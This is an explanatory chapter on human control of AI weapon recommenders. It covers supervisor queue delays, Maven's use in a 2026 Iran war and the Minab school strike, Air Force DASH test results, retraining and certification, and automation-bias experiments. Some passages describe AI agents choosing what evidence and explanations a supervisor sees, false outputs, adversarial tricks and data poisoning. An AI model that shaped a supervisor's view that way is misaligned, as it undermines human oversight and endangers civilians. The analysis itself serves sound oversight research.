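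### What makes human control meaningful?

A person can have the final say and still have little influence on the outcome. The British campaign group Article 36 made this concern prominent in 2013, when it called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in a critique of British policy on autonomous weapons. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued in a 2016 briefing paper for the group, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's indication, without understanding the situation, doesn't exercise control in any substantial sense.

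*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

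Both conditions apply to the ranked list of a missile, a gun and a loitering munition from the minelayer example. One of the commander's reasons is to avoid harming ferries. To test tracking, an engineer can move a simulated ferry towards the target and see whether the harm figures and the ranking change. If they don't change because the figures are stored defaults, the list fails the tracking condition, however many people approve it.

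The list could fail the tracing condition because no single person knows enough. An engineer may know that the munition's harm figure of 0.005 assumes a working radio link, while the supervisor knows that the enemy is jamming the radios. If neither knows both facts, nobody understands the recommendation well enough to answer for it. Showing the assumption on the screen would give the supervisor both facts, which requiring an extra signature would not do.

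A system's place on the ten levels doesn't determine whether it meets these conditions. A narrow preset response to supersonic missiles could meet both in veto mode if the captain has tested it and understands it, while hurried approval of an unexplained list could fail both.

Critics usually complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" is too vague. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that its imprecision is part of its appeal, because governments can endorse it while disagreeing about what it requires. Engineers also can't test software against the word "meaningful". Supporters reply that law has long worked with open terms such as "reasonable", which become more exact as people apply them. Roff and Moyes also list what control needs, including predictable technology, accurate information for the user and enough time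 to intervene.

That reply is good enough for designers, who can turn each item into a test, as with the simulated ferry. It is less useful to negotiators, because neither the list nor the two conditions set a minimum for time or understanding. People also disagree partly because they want control to achieve different things. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) lists four purposes: safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. The same arrangement can be adequate for one purpose and useless for another. For example, a signed approval identifies somebody to hold responsible but may not make the shot any safer.

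### The arithmetic of waiting

Enough time to intervene is the easiest of these requirements to calculate. Suppose a supervisor takes 45 seconds on average to check a recommendation, and recommendations arrive at random, one every 60 seconds on average. The supervisor is busy three quarters of the time, which looks comfortable. But random arrivals come in bunches, and each recommendation has to wait for those ahead of it. If $s$ is the average length of a check and $a$ is the average gap between arrivals, a simple queue model gives the average time from arrival to decision as

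$$T = \frac{s}{1 - s/a}$$

With one recommendation every 60 seconds, the average time to a decision is 45 ÷ 0.25 = 180 seconds. With one every 50 seconds, it is 45 ÷ 0.10 = 450 seconds. A 20% increase in the arrival rate therefore makes the average time to a decision two and a half times as long, and raises the average number of recommendations waiting or under review from three to nine. If recommendations arrive every 45 seconds or more often, the supervisor never catches up while the rush lasts.

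The model assumes one supervisor who takes recommendations in order and never abandons one. It also assumes that the pace lasts long enough for the queue to reach its average length, but a real attack may end sooner. Most checks in the model are short and a few are very long. If every check took exactly 45 seconds, the averages would be about 113 and 248 seconds. Delay rises steeply near full workload whether check times are varied or fixed, but a navy should measure its own crews rather than rely on the figure of 450 seconds.

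The formula also shows why a supervisor may be tempted to check less. If a recommendation arrives every 50 seconds, cutting the average check from 45 to 30 seconds reduces the time to a decision from 450 seconds to 75. A tired supervisor who skips one step sees the screen clear immediately, while any mistake this causes may not appear until much later. Babick notes that watchkeepers on destroyers often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks, so tiredness is normal during these checks.

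### A missile and a slow boat

Suppose a missile will arrive in two minutes. In the queue model, the share of recommendations still undecided after time $t$ is

$$e^{-t/T}$$

For $t$ = 120 seconds, that is 51% at the slower pace and 77% at the faster one. In approval mode, the ship would not have fired at any of those contacts within two minutes, but in veto mode with a two-minute limit, it would have fired at all of them before the supervisor had finished checking. A display that reported "no veto" for each shot would wrongly suggest that the supervisor had reviewed them all.

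The supervisor could deal with urgent recommendations first. If one recommendation in ten is urgent and the supervisor interrupts other work to handle it, urgent ones take about 49 seconds on average at the faster pace, and the others about 495. Urgent recommendations are then handled much sooner and the others only slightly later, but this depends on the software sorting them correctly. A missile wrongly labeled neutral would wait behind fishing boats or might not enter the queue at all.

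If the contact is a slow boat in the traffic lane, half an hour from the nearest tanker, the crew has time to call it by radio, send a helicopter to look at it or ask headquarters about the rules. Even at the faster pace, only about 2% of recommendations are still undecided after 30 minutes, so keeping a human decision has very little downside in this case.

A long queue can still make the estimate of harm to bystanders out of date. For example, a 20-knot ferry travels about 4.6 kilometres in 450 seconds. The software should therefore recalculate the estimate immediately before approval.

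The choice of mode also depends on which mistake the captain fears more if time runs out. Let $h$ be the probability that the contact is hostile, $M$ the loss if the ship fails to fire at a real attacker, and $W$ the loss if it fires at somebody harmless. Leaving aside the chance that the shot misses, veto mode is better for the undecided contacts when

$$hM > (1-h)W, \quad \text{or} \quad h > \frac{W}{M+W}$$

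If a captain considers a wrongful shot four times as bad as a missed attack, $h$ has to exceed 0.8. It would easily do so for an object flying just above the waves at supersonic speed. It probably would not for a boat that might be laying mines or fishing, but the boat also leaves time for approval. A ship could therefore use veto mode for the missile and approval mode for the boat at the same time, if the software can tell them apart.

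### Maven in the Iran war

Wartime use of Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military headquarters, has tested some of these questions. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system combines intelligence from many sources on one map, and image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. An algorithm can then recommend and rank aircraft or other forces that could strike a target. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is roughly level 3 for the choice of action, and the earlier stages are much more automated.

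In the war on Iran, Maven also helped choose weapons. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, the software identified the unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action that included the munitions to use. This is the closest public wartime parallel to the frigate's ranked list, although it comes from a headquarters that mostly planned attacks on land.

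American officials and analysts have given three figures for the pace:

| Period | Targets | Average gap between targets |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| 96 hours | More than 2,000 | 2.9 minutes |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 4.2 minutes |

CSIS gives the first-day figure, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Stanley gave the 38-day total at a conference. The 96-hour figure comes from Stanley's sworn statement to a federal court, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

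The average of 2.9 minutes is the gap between targets rather than the time anyone spent on each one. Teams can work in parallel, and planners can prepare targets before a war starts. If 100 people had each handled separate targets around the clock, each person would have had 4.8 hours per target. Ten people would have had 29 minutes. The average covers only targets that forces attacked, so it doesn't show how many recommendations people rejected. No single commander could have examined every target closely, because that would have meant a decision every 173 seconds for four days without sleep. People must have shared the approvals, given them in batches or made many of the judgments in advance.

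IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that Stanley's statement supported an effort to block a lawsuit over pollution from data facilities belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Pentagon therefore had a reason to emphasize the role of xAI's model, Grok, in the strikes. Common Dreams quotes the statement as crediting a government version of Grok, used within Maven, with enabling the attacks. Maven had also been using Anthropic's Claude, so both companies' models may have contributed, but the statement as quoted doesn't establish what either model did for any particular target.

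Staffing figures give a better idea of the pressure on judgment. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites this as the kind of saving that AI could bring to other military work. If output and working hours were the same, each target received about 1% as much human time as in 2003.

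Much of the lost time had been spent collecting data. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon's Maven project, said that this used to take 97% of people's time, leaving only 3% for analysis. But if people now have 1% of the earlier time and spend all of it on analysis, they analyse each target for only a third as long as before. This calculation is rough because the 1% and 3% figures describe different settings, and software now does some of the analysis. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but it gives no error rates to support this.

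Former commanders who spoke to Task & Purpose mostly welcomed the speed. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled having too few analysts to process all the information his forces collected. David Deptula distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. That distinction is useful at the moment of firing but harder to apply earlier, when software may determine which buildings anyone considers attacking.

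### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Two officials told The Intercept (2026) that American military investigators had preliminarily found that US forces attacked the school by mistake, using long-outdated coordinates.

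The outdated information is the best-supported part of the explanation. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed separating walls by about 2017 and a football field a year later. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from that database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which cites a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials.

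The role of AI is less certain. In March, Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had found that over-reliance on AI was a contributing cause. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

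These accounts are compatible, since people could have failed to update the record and then trusted software to detect the error. A July report is harder to reconcile with them. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of speed. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a different program from the one the staff trusted, or different people saw them.

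No public evidence establishes that an AI model selected the school or mistook it for a military building. In October the Pentagon had still not released its report, and officials intended to hold it until after the November elections. The reported finding about over-reliance on AI therefore rests on the accounts of anonymous officials, although several of them took part in the investigation.

A supervisor's final approval could not correct the error if the supervisor looked at the same old record as the software. There were better chances to prevent the attack earlier. Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing and assessing a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab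 site. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a source told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies.

### When software decides what the supervisor sees

Davidovic argues that AI agents will make late approval even weaker. An agent here is a language model that plans its own steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and continues until it reaches its goal. Davidovic focuses on agents that combine intelligence and help manage a battle, and names four features that make them useful for this work.

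- An agent takes the initiative. It can send a drone for another look, and it decides when to consult a person.
- It interprets loose material, such as a patrol report that mentions "a small convoy", along with its own instructions.
- It breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as circumstances change.
- It remembers earlier events and may treat two similar contacts differently because of them.

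Each feature moves a judgment from a person to the software. On our frigate, an agent might decide that one camera pass is enough to confirm that a boat is a minelayer because a similar boat was one last week. The supervisor would then see a case that looked complete, and would approve or reject it without knowing that another look had been possible.

Davidovic sets a modest test, which is that human judgment must be part of the explanation for why an attack happened, in the everyday sense of explanation. Suppose a police officer gives a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent person faces trial mainly because of how the officer selected the evidence. A supervisor who judges only what an agent has selected is in the same position as the prosecutor.

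One reply is that people have already used their judgment in designing and testing the agent. Davidovic accepts that humans needn't decide every step, but argues that an agent that keeps rewriting its plan can stray too far from what its designers or commander intended. Another reply is that people can monitor the agent while it works. Davidovic doubts that anybody could follow so many decisions in real time without help from another AI, and the person would then be supervising that AI rather than judging the target.

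A critic could also object that captains have always relied on other people to filter information, since no captain looks at every radar echo. The difference is one of degree. A captain can question a human analyst, and testers can run a conventional filter repeatedly on the same data, but an agent whose choices change with its memory is harder to examine either way. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest where the supervisor can't access what the agent left out, and weaker on a ship where the supervisor can open the original radar track or point a camera at the boat. If the supervisor sees a ferry beside the target and refuses to fire, human judgment plainly explains the outcome.

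Davidovic's argument also concerns future systems. Its main example is Lattice, battle-management software from the American company Anduril. There is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs Lattice, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to carrying out attacks. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, fixed parts of the software that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome. Davidovic calls a final human sign-off without such measures "little more than window-dressing".

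### Reasons, doubts and rejected options

A better display can give the supervisor some of that judgment back. The links to source data in Braga and colleagues' design would help, and Babick asks that shipboard AI show why it flagged something and how confident it is. Babick's example is engine maintenance, but the need is greater for weapons, where an error can kill people and the crew has less time to catch it.

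However, explanations take time to read. In the queue example, checks take 45 seconds and recommendations arrive every 50. If a display adds five seconds of reading to each check, no spare time is left and the queue grows without limit. Adding a page of reasons to every recommendation could therefore leave the supervisor less time to think about each one.

The screen should therefore begin with whatever is most likely to change the decision. For the minelayer, the supervisor might see four short lines:

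- **Reason:** two independent signs identify the boat as an enemy minelayer.
- **Doubt:** nobody has updated the figure for radio-link failure in two years.
- **Rejected option:** the missile exceeds the limit on harm to other ships.
- **What would change the ranking:** a ferry will enter the danger area in four minutes.

A supervisor who has time can open each line to see the full evidence. For the missile, even four lines may be too many, and the explanation is more useful beforehand, when the captain decides whether to allow an automatic response.

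"Doubt" should cover the age and origin of the information as well as a percentage. A model can correctly identify a military compound with 95% confidence in an image that is seven years old. At Minab, a prominent date might have helped more than a confidence score. The agent problem also applies here, because software that selects the evidence can also select the explanation. At least one line should come directly from a source that the recommending software doesn't control, such as the live camera picture or the date in the original record.

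If CNN's sources are right, a warning alone isn't enough when commanders want speed. A stronger design would treat expired intelligence as a hard limit, like a no-strike list, and withhold the recommendation to attack a fixed site until a named person has checked the site again. This would slow an opening bombardment, and commanders would have to agree to the delay before the war started. It need not slow a frigate's defence against an incoming missile, because that defence relies on data from the ship's own radar that is only seconds old.

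## How good are the recommendations?

A supervisor with a minute to decide depends heavily on the software being right. The best public evidence on its accuracy comes from the US Air Force rather than a navy. In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, programmers had at most two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons from a control room. The Air Force then compared the tools' results with those of crews working without them. Nearly all the published figures come from the Air Force's own press releases and officers, who had an interest in success.

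### Three experiments in 2025

DASH 1, in April, dealt with a step before the choice of weapon. Given an object on the map, the software had to identify which actions were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking the object to rescuing it. Four companies and a military coding team wrote the tools. Crews of American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that decisions took a seventh of the time with the new software. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

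The colonel in charge said the software's errors were "on par with human error". If that means an equal error rate, twice as many answers would contain twice as many wrong ones. The crews used the software in their second battle, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice.

DASH 2, held in July, came closest to the frigate's problem. The software had to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Six companies and one military team took part. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools responded in under ten seconds. They offered 30 times as many options as crews working alone and were about as accurate as those crews. In one case only 70% of the recommendations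 were valid, though the department said a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A supervisor who spent 45 seconds on each solution would need almost four hours to review one problem's solutions. In practice, the supervisor would see only the top few, but the department didn't publish how often those are valid, which is the useful figure.

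Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave reporters a more cautious account that September. He said the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, compared with three in about 16 minutes for human staff, but its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle and says they take more expertise to catch. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to do better.

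Breaking Defense calculated from the general's numbers that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, had put the gain at 16 times. The two figures may measure different things. Time spent checking the plans would shrink either gain. If an officer needs five minutes to check the ten plans, the whole job takes about a third of the original 16 minutes.

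DASH 3, in September, required complete plans, with sequences of actions and their routes, timing and supporting forces. Six companies and a military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software generated plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

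### How much does the 97% show?

The 97% is the best software's score, while the 48% seems to describe the crews in general. Picking the best of several scores favours tools that were lucky. If seven tools each produce viable plans 90% of the time, and judges examine 20 plans from each, there is about a 60% chance that at least one tool gets a perfect score. Luck alone could hardly raise a tool's score from 48% to 97%, so the best software probably did beat the crews on this test. But it might well score lower on a second test, which the Air Force should run before buying the software.

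Henley doesn't give the number of plans the judges examined. If they examined 33 and rejected one, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to almost 100%. If they examined 300 and rejected nine, the range would be about 94% to 99%.

In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) does not report who the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from software. Henley describes a follow-up experiment in May 2026 in which operators acted as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat directly behind them. This is a good way to improve a tool, but independent judges who don't know the source of each plan would grade it more reliably.

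In DASH 1, the software's recommendations had to follow the rules of engagement. For DASH 3, Ohlund listed risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces as things the software considered but didn't mention the rules, so a plan that broke one might still have been judged viable and tactically valid.

The human score is surprisingly low for professionals. Perhaps the judges were strict, or the crews were planning outside their normal work. The example DASH 3 tasks include space and cyber problems, and Ohlund has said that an air battle manager has no authority to carry out space or cyber actions. Software that beats people at an unfamiliar task won't necessarily beat a frigate's crew at defending its own ship.

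The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The 97% is therefore little evidence that the software could now handle cloud, the problem the general described after DASH 2. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. That is high praise for a planning aid, but a crew with a missile on the way has no time to complete a partial plan.

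An officer on the programme has called the tools "directly translatable" to the Navy. The claim is most believable for fleet headquarters, which also plan over many minutes. It is less believable for the frigate's operations room, because the target in DASH 2 had already been identified, whereas the target's identity may be what the frigate's crew doubts most. The minelayer falls in between, because the crew has time to compare weapons but the surrounding traffic keeps moving.

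On a ship, the steps also depend on each other. The May 2026 experiment joined the three DASH functions into one sequence, with different companies' tools handling different steps. If each tool is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole sequence is right 0.97³ ≈ 91% of the time. At 90% each, that falls to 73%. A later tool could correct an earlier mistake or build on it. One captain said the tools let a team finish five or six tasks in the time it used to need for one. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Those trends do not establish the error rate.

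### How recommendations fail

Wrong track data can ruin a recommendation before the ranking starts, as with the airliner that an operator labelled hostile. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, studied a similar danger in training data. In their analysis of a ship defending itself, bad training data could let a real attack through or lead the ship to attack somebody harmless. A better model might detect that a "hostile" track is following an airline route, but it can't recover an echo that the radar filter has discarded.

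A learned model can be confident and wrong about situations unlike its training data. ARI gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition had been trained on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and American staff used Maven to follow refugees, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Broader training has made newer models less prone to such failures, and retraining can fill a gap once somebody finds it, but wars keep producing situations that nobody has recorded.

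A badly chosen objective is hard to fix with a stronger program. If the score leaves out cloud, which can block infrared seekers, an infrared-guided weapon may still score best, and a faster optimiser will only find the same bad plan sooner. Somebody has to notice the missing factor. Newer language models could help, because their training data covers a great deal about weather and sensors, and they could flag problems with the plan before an officer sees it.

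Language models can also produce false information. For example, one might recommend a missile that the ship fired an hour ago, or cite a rule that isn't in the orders. Ohlund said that his team observed no such "hallucinations" in DASH 3, but warned that models without training in military jargon and acronyms were a particular risk. The War Zone's headline uses the word for DASH 2, although the known example there was an omission. Ordinary software can catch some false information by checking a recommended missile against the ship's stock list, but checking every statement in a plan won't reveal an omission, such as a failure to account for the weather. Newer language models make fewer simple mistakes than those of 2025. The stock check remains worthwhile because they still sometimes fill gaps with false information.

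Enemies will also try to deceive the software. ARI describes an experiment in which a few pieces of tape made an image-recognition program read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. It also warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the training data so that the model learns, for example, to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Developers can train newer models to resist known tricks, but an enemy can keep looking for other tricks.

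Some failures come from how programs interact. Cruz and colleagues describe a case in which two AI aids disagree, the system picks the wrong action, and the threat hits a friendly target. Testing each aid separately would miss this kind of failure.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a recommender gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

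$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below about 1%, but the trials can't show it is any lower. The last column below assumes that the true rate equals the bound.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of a failure in the next 100 recommendations |
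|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Getting it back down to 1% takes about 470 trials in total, with no further failures.

These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. DASH 2's 6,000 solutions were answers to about 20 problems, and a tool that misunderstands one problem may get all 300 solutions to it wrong in the same way. The sample size for predicting how the tool will handle a new problem is therefore closer to 20 than to 6,000. Similarly, if DASH 3 also had about 20 independent problems, finding no hallucinations in them would still be consistent with hallucinations in up to 14% of new problems.

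They also hold only for the conditions in the test. Suppose 10 of the frigate's 300 clean trials included a fishing fleet. Those ten trials show only that the failure rate among fishing boats is below about 26%, which is a serious problem for a ship heading for a crowded strait. An enemy makes this worse by steering the encounter towards conditions the software handles badly. Testers should run extra trials in the most dangerous conditions, report each result separately, and have a team try to fool the software.

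The kind of failure also matters. If 3% of recommendations are bad and one arrives every minute, the supervisor gets about two bad ones an hour. That rate might be tolerable if they only waste ammunition, but not if they endanger ferries. A navy needs a separate, much lower limit for dangerous recommendations, and far more trials to show that the software meets it.

Only simulation can supply thousands of trials at a reasonable cost, but those trials can't reveal problems caused by conditions the simulator doesn't model. Thirty thousand successful runs under clear skies wouldn't have exposed the problem with cloud. Recordings from real patrols and a smaller number of live exercises can show whether the simulated results are believable.

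### Retraining at sea

Retraining can repair a known weakness within hours, but it also makes earlier test results less relevant.

Updating Aegis with lessons from its missions used to take weeks or months, because it meant changing the software and then testing and certifying it again. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) describes a faster method. Specialists ashore analyse a ship's mission data and produce a new file of weights, the numbers that determine how a learned model responds to its input. The certified program stays the same, automated tests check the result, and the process takes days or even hours.

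A certified program can behave differently when its weights change. In the earlier example with two weapons, lowering one target's value from 6 to 3 changed the best plan without any change to the code. New radar weights might make Aegis better at spotting drones but worse at telling helicopters from missiles. Three hundred trials of the old version without a failure are some evidence about the new one, since most of the system is unchanged, but they don't establish the same 1% bound for it.

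Lockheed Martin also says that machine learning is making Aegis better at identifying the best weapon for defence. Its detailed example covers only the radar, so it is unclear how much a learned model influences the choice of weapon. But even a radar update can change the recommendation, because the ranking uses the radar's tracks. Tests should therefore cover the whole process from the radar echo to the recommended weapon.

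Live firings are far too slow and expensive to repeat for every update, but engineers can rerun old tests in simulators. If each of 3,000 scenarios lasts ten minutes, running them one at a time takes 500 hours, so engineers would need many simulators working in parallel to keep up. They would also need new scenarios, because keeping only the updates that pass the same 3,000 tests would gradually tune the model to those tests, and its score would improve faster than its performance at sea.

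The company and the Navy want to move the processing onto the ships so that Aegis can learn in almost real time. Two ships in the same convoy could then run different versions of Aegis and get different recommendations for the same contact, unless each update still passes through a common test.

A similar cycle for other shipboard systems uses the Navy's Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK) to gather training data aboard ships. Applied Intuition, which also makes software for driverless cars, delivered the first kit in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026). Applied Intuition (2026) says retraining takes place off the ship and updates return over the air with "minimal sailor intervention".

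The DECK prototype ran no production AI on the ships, but the follow-up system for five destroyers will, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers*. The new system combines cameras and infrared sensors to detect and classify vessels and warn the bridge about those on dangerous courses. The destroyers can receive updated models at sea, and the same equipment could later run other detection models.

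A bad update to this system would usually do less harm than a bad update to a weapon recommender, but the data it sends back could still mislead the engineers who retrain it. Ships send back useful clips when bandwidth and security allow. If the software picks clips based on what it has detected, the engineers will seldom see the boats it missed. Adding a random sample of ordinary footage would help. "Minimal sailor intervention" also means that a watchkeeper may not know the model changed overnight and may rely on habits learned from the old one.

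Retraining can be faster still. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that during the RIMPAC naval exercise in 2026, operators labelled new underwater sounds, retrained a sonar model in under five minutes, and sent the update to helicopters in flight. This speed is useful against a submarine that nobody has heard before. But the company gives no error rates from before or after the updates, and one wrong label could quickly affect every aircraft that receives the new model. It would be safer to treat the first detections from a newly retrained model as a reason to check again rather than as positive identification.

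### Certification before and after purchase

ARI wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for a military AI system. The supplier would have to show that the system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also have to provide a model card, a standard document that describes the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers have validated the system, the known ways it fails, and the uses it isn't certified for.

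The timing makes sense because a navy has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. For our frigate, a good card would show that only 10 of 300 trials included fishing boats, so a captain could refuse to rely on the software in the strait. Similar cards for the DASH tools would have answered most of the questions about the 97%. This may soon matter in practice. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, an officer on the programme has said that tools validated in DASH can move to classified networks for operational use.

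If a system receives new weights every week, a certificate issued when the contract is signed would quickly go out of date. Each card should apply to one version, and each update should come with its own test results. The ship should record which version produced each recommendation, so that investigators can reproduce a bad one.

Certification can't prevent every failure, so the design has to limit the damage. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Navy, recommends four kinds of safeguard. On the frigate, an inherently safe design could make it impossible for the recommender to fire a weapon. A safety reserve could set the working limit on harm to bystanders at 0.005 when the orders allow 0.01. A fail-safe could restore the last well-tested version of the recommender when a new one behaves oddly. Operating procedures could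 require the crew to try each update on recorded traffic before relying on it.

The main objection to all this is delay. A ship that waits months for a certificate may meet a new type of drone that its radar filter doesn't recognise, and sailors could die. The answer is probably to match the testing to what the update is allowed to do. If the ship has enough computing power, it could run the new version beside the old one, show the crew where the two differ, and keep automatic fire under the old version until the new one has passed as many tests.

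## Do people catch a bad recommendation?

Testing can make bad recommendations rarer, but some will still reach the supervisor, who may approve them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers call the opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's good advice, algorithm aversion. Either could be fatal on our frigate. The supervisor might approve a shot at the airliner that an operator labelled hostile, or reject a sound recommendation to fire at an incoming missile.

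Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. Approving the shot at the airliner is an error of commission, because the supervisor acts on wrong advice. An error of omission means missing something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a missile that the software labelled neutral and left off the list of targets. A supervisor can make this error even after checking every recommendation perfectly, because the software made no recommendation about the missile. Most experiments test only errors of commission, since it is easy to show people a wrong answer and count how many accept it.

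### Choosing a missile with a ranked list

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that controllers could redirect in flight. A single strike could involve up to 128 missiles. Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Stephanie Guerlain of the University of Virginia tested whether software should recommend which missile to send to a new target.

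Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* describes an experiment with 64 engineering students, who trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Each student then solved two problems using a printed table of missiles and targets. In one problem, the table also ranked the three possible missiles from worst to best. The experimenters gave half of the students intelligence that the ranking didn't take into account and that made its first choice wrong.

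The students decided much faster with the ranking, which explained about 37% of the variation in decision time not due to other effects. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly, but they made significantly more mistakes when the ranking was wrong. Each student saw a ranking only once, on paper, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a trained officer would make the same mistake.

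It did influence the next prototype, in which Cummings and Guerlain let the software remove missiles that couldn't do the job but left out the ranking, so the controller had to compare the rest. They planned to reconsider this once controllers had gained experience. They also cite an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder on pilots dealing with in-flight icing. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong. An aid that is usually right can therefore raise average performance and still make people do worse in the cases where it is wrong.

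### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's, practised five times, and then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random.

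People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident in AI. But these figures include every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the group with the most background didn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice.

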